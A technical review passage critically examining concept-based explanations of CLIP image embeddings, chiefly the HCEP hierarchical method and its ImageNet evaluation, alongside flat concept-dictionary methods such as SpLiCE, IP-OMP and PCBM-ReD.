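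Another problem with the list for basket is that eight of its ten texts contain the word "basket" or "baskets". The other two are about woven rattan. CLIP's best description of basket − container is therefore "basket". The last atom on the path thus explains the label by repeating it, which HCEP uses difference atoms to avoid. The final phrase hides the repetition because GPT-5 is not allowed to use the word.

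Any vector, even a random one, has ten closest texts, so listing them doesn't prove that the atom has a clear meaning. One simple check would be to run the last step without the category names. Another would be to give GPT-5 the right names with the texts for a different atom. If it still produced "white fur" for polar bears, the words would be coming from the category names and not the atom. Nguyen and colleagues report neither check, so the third premise, that people can understand each atom, rests on a few plausible examples.

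### Tests by removing or swapping atoms

In HCEP's own classifier, removing an atom while leaving the other coefficients unchanged lowers the score for "cat" by the atom's coefficient times its weight for "cat". These products would show which steps on the path mattered most, but Nguyen and colleagues don't publish them. They also don't test whether the atoms matter to CLIP's own decisions.

*Why Fake?* (2026) demonstrates such a test on detectors that distinguish real images from deepfakes. The method splits a detector's internal vector into a neutral part and a list of concept coefficients. It then replaces one input's coefficients with another's and feeds the combined vector back into the original detector. In 87.3% of cases, the prediction changed to match the input that supplied the coefficients. This is good evidence that the coefficients influence the decision, but it doesn't establish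 that each concept has the right name.

Applying this test to HCEP would be less informative than it sounds. Replacing the whole cat path with the whole dog path moves an embedding by the difference between the average cat and the average dog, because the intermediate vectors cancel out. That would probably change CLIP's label to "dog" even if the intermediate categories were nonsense. Swapping a single upper step is also hard to interpret, because changing "mammal" to "bird" while keeping cat − mammal produces an embedding that corresponds to no class.

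Removing the last atom gives a clearer prediction. CLIP should still score mammal labels above others, but no longer score "cat" above "dog". Editing the photo would also test whether the atoms match their names. If the atom for polar bear means white fur, digitally colouring the bear brown should reduce that atom's coefficient and leave the one for "bear" roughly unchanged. HCEP has no published results from either test.

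### User studies

User studies are rare in this field. *Keeping Parts Honest* cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI include one. In its own pilot study, 33 participants predicted the model's decisions better with explanations from its method than with those from three other methods. *FaCT* (2025) used a design that would suit HCEP's atoms. It showed people the ten images that most strongly activated a concept and asked whether the concept was interpretable, collecting 38 complete responses. Nguyen and colleagues report no user study.

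The closest evidence on path explanations comes from three surveys by Wan and colleagues, all on models trained on CIFAR-10. In one, people saw three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses when shown the path and its probabilities, and in 87 of 600 when shown saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that influenced the model. Guessing would produce about 200 right answers, so the paths were only slightly better than chance and the saliency maps were much worse, though Wan and colleagues describe the paths as nearly three times better than the saliency maps. The survey left out the final step of each path to avoid revealing the label, which made the roughly 37% of the model's errors that occur at that step impossible to spot.

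Another survey used images so blurred that people classified only 27% of them correctly without help. They then saw two conflicting predictions, one explained by a path and one by a saliency map. Each was right in 30% of cases, and both were wrong in the remaining 40%. People agreed with the prediction explained by a path 52% of the time and with the one explained by a saliency map 28% of the time. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust. Since both models were equally accurate, it could just as well mean that paths persuade people more than they should.

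The last survey supports the same conclusion. When both models predicted the same class, 65.9% of the people who chose between the two explanations preferred the path. For images that the models misclassified, the figure rose to 73.5%. HCEP's paths might have a similar effect, because a sequence like artifact → implement → tool looks like careful reasoning even when the leaf is wrong.

### Several objects and missing classes

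A photo with two objects breaks HCEP's assumption of one class per image, but the coefficients and the residual might reveal the problem. Suppose the embedding of a photo with a live cat and a plush cat is halfway between the two class vectors, at (2, 2, 1.5, 1, 0) in the hand-set example. The cat path fits best, with coefficients of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The 0.5 for "animal" is suspiciously low, and the residual, (0, 2, 0, 0, 0), is half of the toy atom. A second search on the residual would find the toy. Real embeddings won't mix this neatly, and Nguyen and colleagues don't test such images.

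Wan and colleagues found a comparable signal in their trees. If a model's predictions have low uncertainty at most steps on a path but very high uncertainty at one, the image may have two plausible labels. They ranked ImageNet photos by the difference in uncertainty between the most and least uncertain steps. About half of the top-ranked photos they display contain two objects that could each have supplied the label. Ranking by an ordinary network's uncertainty between its top two classes was less effective at finding such photos.

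Adding a missing class to the taxonomy, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, requires knowing that the class is missing and having images to compute its vector. Stopping at a higher level would be more practical, because "vehicle" is a correct and useful answer for an unfamiliar vehicle.

Some evidence suggests that the upper levels of a tree can handle unfamiliar classes. Wan and colleagues took a model trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes and tested it on images of other animals and vehicles. The tree's animal-or-vehicle node was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary network. Hase and colleagues' prototype network put 62.2% of images from unseen classes in the right broad category, far above the 17% expected by chance but no better than the 62.3% for a network without prototypes. The prototype network also made confident mistakes, such as classifying a revolver as an "everyday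 object" with a probability of 0.992.

Deciding when to stop moving down the tree is a separate problem. Hase and colleagues trained a detector at each parent node to distinguish familiar subclasses from new ones, and it was right 73.7% of the time on an even mix of the two. Schwalbe and colleagues used a simpler rule, which stops at a node if the image matches its best child less closely than almost all the training images did at that point. On the three larger datasets, this rule brought the answers closer to the last correct node in the tree. They found no significant improvement in the distance to the true class in a human-made ontology.

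HCEP could adopt a similar rule and stop when the next atom barely reduces the residual. A path that ended at "tool" would then contain information about the photo that a lookup from a leaf label could not supply.

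## Measured accuracy and path recovery on real images

Nguyen and colleagues tested HCEP on three collections of labelled photographs and compared its labels and paths with those of four other methods. HCEP recovered far more of the correct path than ordinary OMP in every ImageNet run. It also classified images more accurately than the other interpretable methods when labelled images were scarce, but OMP and a concept bottleneck model were more accurate with the full training set.

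### Datasets and baselines

The three collections are ImageNette (ten classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). WordNet supplies the taxonomy for ImageNette and ImageNet, and a language model wrote the one for CIFAR-100. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP that processes an image in patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Four of the five methods turn its embedding into a code with one entry per atom:

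- HCEP's code contains the coefficients of the path that HB-OMP finds.
- OMP searches the same dictionary without the path restriction.
- Hierarchical nearest neighbour starts at the root and keeps moving to the child whose vector is most similar to the image. Its code has a 1 for each node on the way and a 0 everywhere else.
- The concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns from annotated images to score all the atoms at once.

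A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from the codes of four of the methods. The fifth, the nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier, uses no codes and serves as a black-box reference.

The CBM is the only method that needs annotations of concepts as well as classes. The concept annotations presumably come from each class's taxonomy path. If so, the CBM trains on the same paths that later count as the correct answers.

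### Scoring a path

Let S be the set of atoms a method chooses for a photo, and P the set of atoms on the true class's path. Then

support precision = |S ∩ P| / |S|

support recall = |S ∩ P| / |P|

where |S ∩ P| is the number of chosen atoms that lie on the path. In the plow example, the true path has five atoms: artifact, instrumentality, implement, tool and plow. OMP also chose five atoms, but only "tool" was on the path, so its precision and recall are both 20%. HCEP found all five and scores 100% on both.

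Suppose HCEP had misclassified the plow as a shovel. Its path would have been artifact, instrumentality, implement, tool, hand tool and shovel. Four of these six atoms are correct, for a precision of 67%, and they cover four of the five true atoms, for a recall of 80%. Every atom counts equally, so missing "plow" lowers recall as much as missing "artifact" would, although only "plow" separates the class from other tools.

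### Results on ImageNet

The table gives percentages at sparsity level 14, which allows up to 14 atoms in a code. The columns show how many training images each class had.

| Measure | Method | 12 images | 25 images | 50 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | HCEP | 52.1 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 65.2 |
| | OMP | 45.8 | 52.9 | 57.4 | 70.7 |
| | CBM | 24.7 | 34.4 | 44.0 | 78.5 |
| | Hierarchical nearest neighbour | 28.1 | 29.0 | 29.8 | 15.7 |
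| Support precision | HCEP | 71.2 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 70.1 |
| | OMP | 15.6 | 16.3 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| | CBM | 30.5 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 45.6 |
| | Hierarchical nearest neighbour | 47.9 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 34.9 |
| Support recall | HCEP | 71.8 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| | OMP | 36.6 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 41.0 |
| | CBM | 60.0 | 62.9 | 66.2 | 97.3 |
| | Hierarchical nearest neighbour | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.1 | 28.7 |

These numbers are the same in the November 2025 draft and the February 2026 preprint. The CVPR version shows the results as a chart and describes the same pattern.

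With 50 or fewer images per class, HCEP leads on all three measures. With the full training set of about 1,280 images per class, it comes third of four in accuracy, 5.5 points behind OMP and 13.3 behind the CBM. Its recall is also far below the CBM's. The claim in the table's original caption that HCEP improves all three measures "over all baselines" is true only of the first three columns.

Nguyen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the advantage with few images. HCEP and OMP get their atoms by averaging embeddings, whereas the CBM has to learn a separate predictor for each concept. With 768 weights for each of about 1,859 atoms, the CBM must learn 1.4 million weights from 12,000 images. The path restriction gives HCEP a further advantage over OMP because it excludes many irrelevant atoms. Photos of the same class then tend to have similar codes, so the linear classifier needs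 fewer examples.

With more data, the restriction becomes a disadvantage. A classifier with enough examples can learn what the snowmobile atom indicates about a plow, but HCEP's codes never include that atom. They also contain fewer coefficients, because HB-OMP stops at a leaf, usually after six or seven atoms, whereas OMP can continue to 14. HCEP still beats OMP with few images, even though OMP's classifier gets about twice as many coefficients per photo.

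The columns may differ in length of training as well as in number of images. Nguyen and colleagues list one batch size for ImageNet, 16,384 images, and 1,000 passes over the data for the linear classifier. Twelve images per class fit into a single batch, so training would consist of 1,000 updates, compared with almost 80,000 on the full dataset. If all runs used the same settings, some of the improvement from left to right, especially the CBM's, could come from longer training.

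The CVPR abstract describes HCEP's accuracy as "competitive", which is fair compared with OMP but generous compared with CLIP. Even with the full training set, HCEP scores below the 76.2% that Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model reached without labelled images, so someone who only wants a label has little reason to use it.

### Why more images don't improve the paths

HCEP's accuracy rises by 13 points from the first column to the last, but its precision and recall barely change and are slightly lower on the full data than with 12 images per class. The extra images evidently help the linear classifier but not the search. This makes sense if most path errors come from each photo's distance from its class average, because a better estimate of the average can't reduce that distance. The ties between opposite siblings described earlier don't depend on the amount of data either.

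The results for hierarchical nearest neighbour are much stranger. They hardly change between 12 and 50 images, which suggests that the class vectors are already stable. But with all images, accuracy falls by almost half, from 29.8% to 15.7%, and recall drops from 44.1% to 28.7%. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the fall, although an average over more than a thousand photos should be at least as good as one over 50.

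The full-data run may have used a different setup, such as another version of the taxonomy or different preprocessing. HCEP relies on the same class vectors, and its precision also fell in that run, by 2.9 points. If something was wrong with the vectors or the tree, HCEP's accuracy of 65.2% may also be too low, so its 5.5-point deficit to OMP is less certain than it appears in the table. A rerun with 100, 200 and 500 images per class would show where OMP overtakes HCEP.

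### Precision with 14 forced guesses

The precision figures exaggerate HCEP's lead because the methods return different numbers of atoms. HCEP and hierarchical nearest neighbour stop at a leaf, but OMP and the CBM have no such stopping point. If they always return 14 atoms, then for each photo

precision = recall × path length / 14

A plow's path has five atoms, so a method that found all five but had to add nine others would have a precision of only 36%.

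The published figures fit this assumption well. Solving for the path length gives about 6.0 atoms from OMP's averages and between 6.6 and 7.1 from the CBM's. The estimates differ because the formula applies to single photos, while the table averages over photos with different path lengths. The CBM's full-data figures give the best estimate, 6.6, because its recall there is nearly perfect.

With an average path of 6.6 atoms, the CBM's precision could be at most about 47%, and it reached 45.6%. It found roughly 6.4 correct atoms per photo, compared with 4.7 for HCEP. Its precision was lower than HCEP's only because it also returned seven or eight atoms per photo that couldn't have been correct.

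It would be fairer to stop every method after as many atoms as the true path has. Precision and recall would then be equal, since |S| and |P| would be the same. A flat method's recall at that point can't be higher than its recall after 14 atoms, because OMP never removes an atom and a CBM that returns its highest-scoring atoms only adds to its list. The recall rows in the table are therefore upper limits on the precision of these two methods at equal length:

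- OMP could reach at most 37 to 41%, far below HCEP's 70 to 73%.
- The CBM could reach at most 60 to 66% with 50 or fewer images per class, so HCEP keeps its lead there.
- With all images, the CBM's limit is 97.3%, and its paths could be much better than HCEP's.

HCEP outperforms OMP, but by less than the figures of 70% and 17.5% suggest. It outperforms the CBM only when labelled images are scarce.

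### A lookup as the missing baseline

The WordNet lookup from the previous section would have average precision and recall at least as high as the label accuracy in the table, because a correct label produces a completely correct path and a wrong one can't score below zero.

With the full training set, the CBM's labels would give at least 78.5% on both measures, compared with 70.1% and 71.1% for HCEP. CLIP's text-based classification is 76.2% accurate without any labelled images, so its precision and recall would be at least 76.2%, higher than HCEP's in any column. The CLIP version in HCEP's experiments may be slightly less accurate than Radford and colleagues' best model, but its wrong labels would also earn partial credit.

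Even the taxonomy paths of HCEP's own predicted labels might be better than the paths its search finds. On the full data, 65.2% of the labels are correct, so the paths of the wrong labels would need to contain only 17% of the true path on average to match HCEP's recall. For comparison, the shovel's path contains 80% of the plow's. With 12 images per class, the required overlap rises to 41%, which is harder to reach but still plausible because classifiers often confuse closely related classes.

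Support precision and recall don't depend on whether a method finds the path before or after the label, so a good score on them is no evidence that HCEP finds the path first, which is supposed to distinguish it from a black box.

### Shorter codes, other datasets and another encoder

Nguyen and colleagues also plot results for different limits on the number of atoms. For ImageNette and CIFAR-100, they emphasise limits of four and five atoms, which match the depths of the two taxonomies. At these limits, HCEP has the highest support precision and recall, and its accuracy is comparable to that of the baselines. These comparisons are more informative than the one at 14 atoms, because the flat methods have to add fewer extra atoms.

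HCEP's accuracy also depends on whether the atom limit allows enough steps to get near a leaf. With a limit of one atom, HCEP can choose only a top-level category such as "animal", and the classifier would have to tell all the animals apart by a single coefficient. OMP can choose any atom in the dictionary, including one specific to a class.

According to the caption of the ImageNet plot, HCEP has higher precision and recall than OMP and hierarchical nearest neighbour. The caption does not mention the CBM, but the main text makes the same claim for all interpretable baselines. The caption is more accurate, since the CBM has a full-data recall of 97.3%.

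The 2026 HCEP poster makes the broader claim that HCEP has the best trade-off between accuracy and support precision on all three datasets. The accuracy axis of its ImageNet plot ends below 70%, so the plot can't include the CBM's 78.5% and probably shows runs with fewer training images. On the full data, the CBM has better accuracy and HCEP has better precision at 14 atoms, so the best trade-off depends on how much someone values each.

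The CIFAR-100 result suggests that HCEP doesn't need an expert taxonomy to beat flat methods at recovering paths, although the result doesn't test the taxonomy itself.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 12 images per class using SigLIP instead of CLIP, and found similar improvements in precision and recall. This makes it unlikely that the results depend on a peculiarity of CLIP's weights. But SigLIP is closely related to CLIP, so a model trained without captions, such as DINO, would be a stronger test of whether the method generalises. Such a model could be used because HCEP's dictionary needs only image embeddings.

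They also compared beam sizes of 1, 4 and 8 on ImageNette, but it has only ten classes, so the results are less informative about large taxonomies than the ImageNet comparison described earlier.

The ImageNet table has no error ranges. Differences of a point or less, such as those between HCEP's precision with 25 and 50 images, may come from the choice of training images. The gaps between HCEP and OMP in precision and recall are much too large to have come from that choice.

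### Agreement with WordNet is not faithfulness

Support precision and recall compare a code with the path of the true class, so they don't measure whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its *predicted* class. If a classifier mistakes a plow for a shovel because the shovel atom is large, a faithful explanation includes the shovel atom, but support precision counts that atom as an error. An explanation that listed the plow's path beside the label "shovel" would score 100% on both metrics while misrepresenting why the model chose that label.

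The paper's conclusions nevertheless now include a claim about faithfulness. In the November 2025 draft, the results "suggest" that hierarchical structure yields "more reliable and interpretable" models. In the CVPR abstract, they "demonstrate" that it leads to "more faithful and interpretable" ones, although the main measurements are still accuracy, support precision and support recall.

An average recall of 71% could also come from very different behaviour. HCEP might find the complete path for 71% of photos and nothing correct for the rest, or it might get the general categories right for nearly every photo and fail near the leaves. A user could rely on the upper steps only in the second case. Reporting recall for each level, along with the share of completely correct paths, would distinguish these cases.

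Testing whether the explanations are useful to people requires different experiments. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* includes a user study and tests in which someone corrects the model's concepts while it is classifying an image. Correcting either broad or fine concepts improved accuracy. A similar test would be easy to set up for HCEP. If the search starts with "toy" for a photo of a cat, a person could change the first step to "animal" and let the search continue. The gain in accuracy per correction would indicate how useful it is to divide the decision into steps.

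### Follow-up work

The only published follow-up so far appears to be by the HCEP team and Lachlan Ewen MacDonald, and it studies the geometry of the embeddings. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, say that the HCEP paper claimed to have observed separate subtrees in CLIP "without specifying how". They introduce a precise measure and compare the real WordNet hierarchy with shuffled versions, a control that the original measurements lacked.

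For each inner node below the root, they find how similar it is to its least similar descendant, setting aside some outliers. They then count as violations all nodes outside its branch, except its ancestors, that are at least that similar to it. A perfect hierarchy would have 0% violations. Leaves don't get a score, which removes the problem that made the original median of zero uninformative.

| Image representation | Violations, real hierarchy | Violations, shuffled hierarchy |
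|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained CLIP encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP encoder | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

These measurements are much better evidence than the HCEP paper offered. In the trained encoder, the real hierarchy has about a tenth as many violations as a shuffled one, so CLIP's category averages follow WordNet's branches. Some of this structure is already in the photographs, since even raw pixels fit the real hierarchy better than a shuffled one. Like the original measurements, though, these concern averages and not individual photos.

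The new paper also moves away from hierarchical orthogonality. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such conditions miss a basic property of a hierarchy: a concept should be more similar to its descendants than to concepts in unrelated branches. They define their measure by that property instead.

Unlike image embeddings, text embeddings have many violations in an untrained encoder, and only training reduces the number. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the way people write captions. People may caption a photo of a labrador with the word "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so "dog" appears with photos of many breeds. Training pulls the vector for "dog" towards the average of those photos' embeddings, and the text vectors take on the arrangement of the image embeddings. They prove a version of this for a simplified model in which the image embeddings are fixed and the text vectors can move freely.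 At the optimum, a node's share of violations among the text vectors is at most its share of violations and near-violations among the image embeddings.

If that carries over to real models, category names might be enough to build HCEP's dictionary, without labelled images. Every atom below the top level is a difference between two text vectors, so a constant offset between text and image vectors would cancel out.

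## Flat dictionaries of named concepts

HCEP needs labelled photos and a taxonomy, but other methods need only a long, unordered list of words and phrases. They rebuild an image's embedding as a weighted sum of CLIP's vectors for these entries. The result reads like a set of tags, in which any words can appear together.

### SpLiCE's vocabulary

The best-known of these methods is SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). It is designed to work without training and is not tied to a particular task. They started with the most frequent one- and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, then removed explicit material, near-duplicates (pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9) and two-word phrases whose vectors were almost the average of their words' vectors. This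 left 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, such as "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party".

### The gap between images and text

These word vectors can't rebuild an image embedding directly because of the modality gap. Bhalla and colleagues measured this gap on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photos. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two images or between two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption.

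Suppose, for example, that all images share a 1 in the first entry and all texts share a 1 in the second, while the last two entries hold the content. A cat photo is (1, 0, 0.5, 0), a truck photo is (1, 0, 0, 0.5), and the word "cat" is (0, 1, 0.5, 0). The cat photo's cosine similarity is 0.8 with the truck photo and only 0.2 with the word "cat". A sum of words with positive weights can't reproduce the cat photo, because its first entry is always 0 instead of 1 and its second is always positive instead of 0.

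SpLiCE removes the gap by centring. It subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, then rescales the results to length 1. If the averages in the example are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), the embeddings of the cat photo and the word "cat" now point the same way. In the MSCOCO data, all three average similarities dropped to zero.

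Subtracting an average could also remove useful content. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues ran SpLiCE on the average image embedding. It returned "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which describe web photos in general and would hardly help distinguish a cat from a truck.

### Non-negative sparse regression

With the centred word vectors as the columns of C and the centred image embedding as z, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

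‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no weight below zero

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights, used in place of the number of non-zero weights. If the dictionary contained only one word, with cosine similarity c to the image, the best weight would be c − λ, or zero if c is below λ. At λ = 0.25, a word with similarity 0.4 would get a weight of 0.15, and one with similarity 0.2 would get a weight of zero. With the full dictionary, no unused word has an inner product above λ with the residual. Values of λ around 0.2 to 0.3 gave codes of 5 to 20 words.

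The weights can't be negative because a negative concept, such as "minus tiger", is hard to interpret. CLIP also doesn't represent opposite concepts as opposite vectors, which would have a similarity of −1. Before centring, the average similarity was 0.72 between a word and its antonym, and 0.87 between a word and the same word preceded by "not". After centring, these figures were 0.14 and 0.61.

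The method also assumes that embeddings combine by addition. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank picture and fitting the picture's embedding as a weighted sum of the two images' embeddings. On ImageNet the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the fitted vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real embedding. The sum captured about 58% of the real embedding's squared length, so it is a rough approximation, much like the fitted sums of Uselis and colleagues.

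### Accuracy with few words

To see what the codes preserve, Bhalla and colleagues turned them back into embeddings and classified those by their similarity to the class names. With 20 to 35 words per image, the results were:

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

The SpLiCE paper describes the drop as minor, which is fair for three datasets but not for VOC 2007. With 512 words, SpLiCE matched CLIP's 55.2% on ImageNet and slightly exceeded its 75.0% on CIFAR-100. But this CLIP model's embeddings have only 512 entries, so a 512-word code is no shorter than the embedding it explains.

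Linear classifiers trained on SpLiCE codes of 3, 6, 23 or 117 words had 95% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 97% for the full embeddings. These figures seem too high for ordinary test accuracy, because a linear classifier on a larger CLIP model reaches only 87.5% on CIFAR-100 in a later paper on concept bottleneck models. They may measure something else, such as accuracy on the training images. The results for classification from class names are better evidence. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats SpLiCE as a method for interpreting embeddings more than for classifying them.

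The codes do much worse at reproducing the embedding itself. By cosine similarity, the real vocabulary often did no better than 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic "noise" in CLIP's embeddings, such as camera position and lighting, which words aren't meant to capture. That is plausible, but classification can't confirm it, because a code could also lose meaningful content without affecting the score, as long as it kept the information that separates the class names.

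Some ImageNet classes, such as "red-breasted merganser", have no good two-word description. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably, but it also brings back the trivial solution that HCEP's difference atoms avoid, in which the best explanation for a merganser is "merganser".

SpLiCE is most useful for finding patterns in whole datasets. For monarch butterflies in ImageNet, it returned "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation photos contained purple flowers. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", and at least 70 of the class's 600 images showed women in bikinis, underwear or partly undressed. HCEP has no atoms that could represent either pattern.

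### Choosing atoms by asking questions

SpLiCE finds all its weights at once, whereas IP-OMP picks concepts one at a time and so can be interpreted as a game of "twenty questions". *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, 2023) starts from Information Pursuit, a procedure that always chooses the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about an unknown quantity. Information Pursuit takes a lot of computation because the value of each question depends on all the earlier answers.

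They found a version of the game with a simple solution:

1. Someone draws a secret random vector Z from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction.
2. The player knows the image embedding x and has to predict its inner product with Z.
3. The player may ask for the inner product of Z with any atom in the dictionary.

Once the player has the answers for some atoms, the player can compute the answer for any weighted sum of those atoms. The only uncertainty left comes from the residual r, the part of x that these atoms can't rebuild. The inner product of r with Z is normally distributed with variance ‖r‖², so the remaining uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ½ ln(2πe‖r‖²). The most informative next question is therefore about the atom that shrinks the residual most.

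OMP uses almost the same rule, but it can pick a different atom when a candidate overlaps with atoms already in the code. Suppose "furry" is (1, 0, 0), "striped" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "spotted" is (0, 0.7, 0.714), and the image is (5, 1, 0). Both methods start with "furry", which leaves the residual (0, 1, 0). OMP then compares inner products, 0.6 for "striped" and 0.7 for "spotted", and picks "spotted", leaving a squared error of 0.51. IP-OMP first removes from each atom the part that "furry" covers and rescales the rest to length 1. "Striped" now scores 1 and "spotted" still scores 0.7, so IP-OMP picks "striped" and rebuilds the image exactly.

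When a node has no more children than the beam size, HCEP's beam search effectively follows IP-OMP's rule rather than OMP's, because it ranks the refitted paths by their residuals.

In simulations with random dictionaries, the two rules recovered the correct code about equally often. But random vectors are a poor model of CLIP's word embeddings, where even antonyms have a similarity of 0.72. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention earlier reports that IP-OMP's rule does better when atoms are strongly correlated.

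To classify images, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used lists of features for each class that earlier researchers had obtained from GPT-3. They embedded these phrases with CLIP and trained a linear classifier on the resulting codes. The comparison with twenty questions is loose here, because IP-OMP's questions narrow down the embedding without regard to the class, which they acknowledge as a limitation. For a photo of an aircraft carrier, the code had a large coefficient for "originated in Sussex, England". This concept helped to describe the embedding but barely affected the label, because its weight in the classifier was very low.

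### Adjusting the concept vectors

Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, object that the connection between IP-OMP and OMP "lacks rigor" because the extra rescaling makes it hard to use OMP's guarantees to prove that IP-OMP minimises the prediction error. This is true of their particular loss, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two algorithms and derive IP-OMP's own rule exactly. They also cite a 2013 theorem by Charles Soussen and colleagues that, for a given set of s atoms, IP-OMP recovers every code on them within s steps if and only if OMP does.

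A stronger objection, from Liang and colleagues, is that CLIP's vector for a phrase may not be the right vector for the concept. They prove that, in an idealised model with perpendicular concepts, an error of at most ε in each concept vector can raise the squared prediction error by an amount proportional to ε².

Their remedy, constrained concept refinement, trains the concept vectors but keeps them close to where they started:

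1. CLIP supplies a vector for each phrase, and a preliminary step spreads these vectors apart.
2. The code for an image consists of its inner products with the concept vectors, with small values set to zero.
3. A linear classifier predicts the class from this code.
4. Training adjusts both the classifier and the concept vectors to reduce errors.
5. After each update, a projection step pulls back any concept vector that has moved more than 0.1 from its starting point.

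On ImageNet, this took about 2 hours, compared with about 33 hours for IP-OMP with codes of 50 concepts. Shortening IP-OMP's codes to 10 concepts cut its time to about 6 hours but reduced its accuracy to about 63%. Refinement was more accurate than IP-OMP and an earlier concept bottleneck model on four of five datasets. The exception was CUB-200, a collection of bird photos, where the bottleneck model had an encoder trained on those birds.

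For vectors of length 1, a shift of 0.1 is a rotation of less than 6°, so a concept probably keeps most of its meaning. But the average shift on ImageNet was 0.097, so nearly all the concepts moved almost as far as the limit allowed. In Liang and colleagues' notation, the shift is measured from the vector after the spreading step, so the average leaves out any change of meaning caused by that step.

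They also prove that refinement can bring the vectors closer to the true concepts if those concepts are perpendicular. Their ImageNet dictionary has about 4,500 concepts, far more than CLIP has dimensions, so the concepts can't all be perpendicular and the proof doesn't cover them. The explanations are also long, averaging 49 concepts per image. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which people coped best with fewer than 32.

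### Concept bottlenecks from a trained encoder

A concept bottleneck model (CBM), such as the one in HCEP's experiments, puts named concepts between the image and the label. In the original version, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2020, people annotate training images with concepts such as wing colour. The network learns to predict these concepts, and a final layer computes the label from the predictions alone. A user who sees a wrongly predicted concept can correct it and get a new label.

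Annotation is expensive, so later CBMs start from a pretrained encoder. Label-free CBMs get their concepts from a language model and use CLIP to score them. The post-hoc CBM of Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues can add a direct connection from the image features to the label. This raises accuracy, but part of the decision then bypasses the concepts.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, try to make that bypass unnecessary with PCBM-ReD. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns its own dictionary, to find recurring directions in CLIP's image embeddings. A multimodal language model describes the images that most activate each direction, and another model summarises these descriptions as candidate concepts. It gives high ratings to concepts that are visible, help separate the classes, and don't rely on the background.

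A greedy search then selects the concepts whose text vectors together best rebuild a sample of image embeddings. For each new image, OMP approximates the embedding with a sparse sum of these vectors. The method discards the residual, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the sum.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent on 11 tasks with CLIP ViT-L/14. The linear probe uses the full embedding, and LaBo is an earlier CBM whose concepts come from a language model.

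| Task | Linear probe | PCBM-ReD | LaBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.9 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Food | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| Aircraft | 64.0 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| Flowers | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Birds (CUB) | 84.5 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Human actions | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| Textures | 81.7 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| Skin tumours | 83.2 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
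| Satellite images | 95.0 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| Average | 87.4 | 87.0 | 85.7 |

PCBM-ReD loses only 0.4 points on average, with the largest losses on skin tumours and satellite images. Gong and colleagues suspect that general-purpose language models lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours precisely. Concepts taken from the images also led to higher accuracy than a list of core WordNet concepts, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB.

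However, high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are right. Without any training labels, PCBM-ReD's rebuilt embeddings came within 0.3 points of CLIP's accuracy on every task, which suggests that they preserve nearly everything CLIP uses to compare images with class names. Any set of vectors that rebuilt the embedding this well would support an equally accurate classifier, whether or not their names described the photo.

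### Describing CLIP's weights in words

All these methods start from a finished embedding, so, like HCEP, they don't explain how the encoder works. CLIP's image encoder contains many attention heads, small units that copy information from parts of the image into a running total that eventually becomes the embedding. To study these heads, Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues developed TextSpan, which matches each head's outputs on a large image collection with text descriptions. They found that some heads specialise in colours, numbers or locations.

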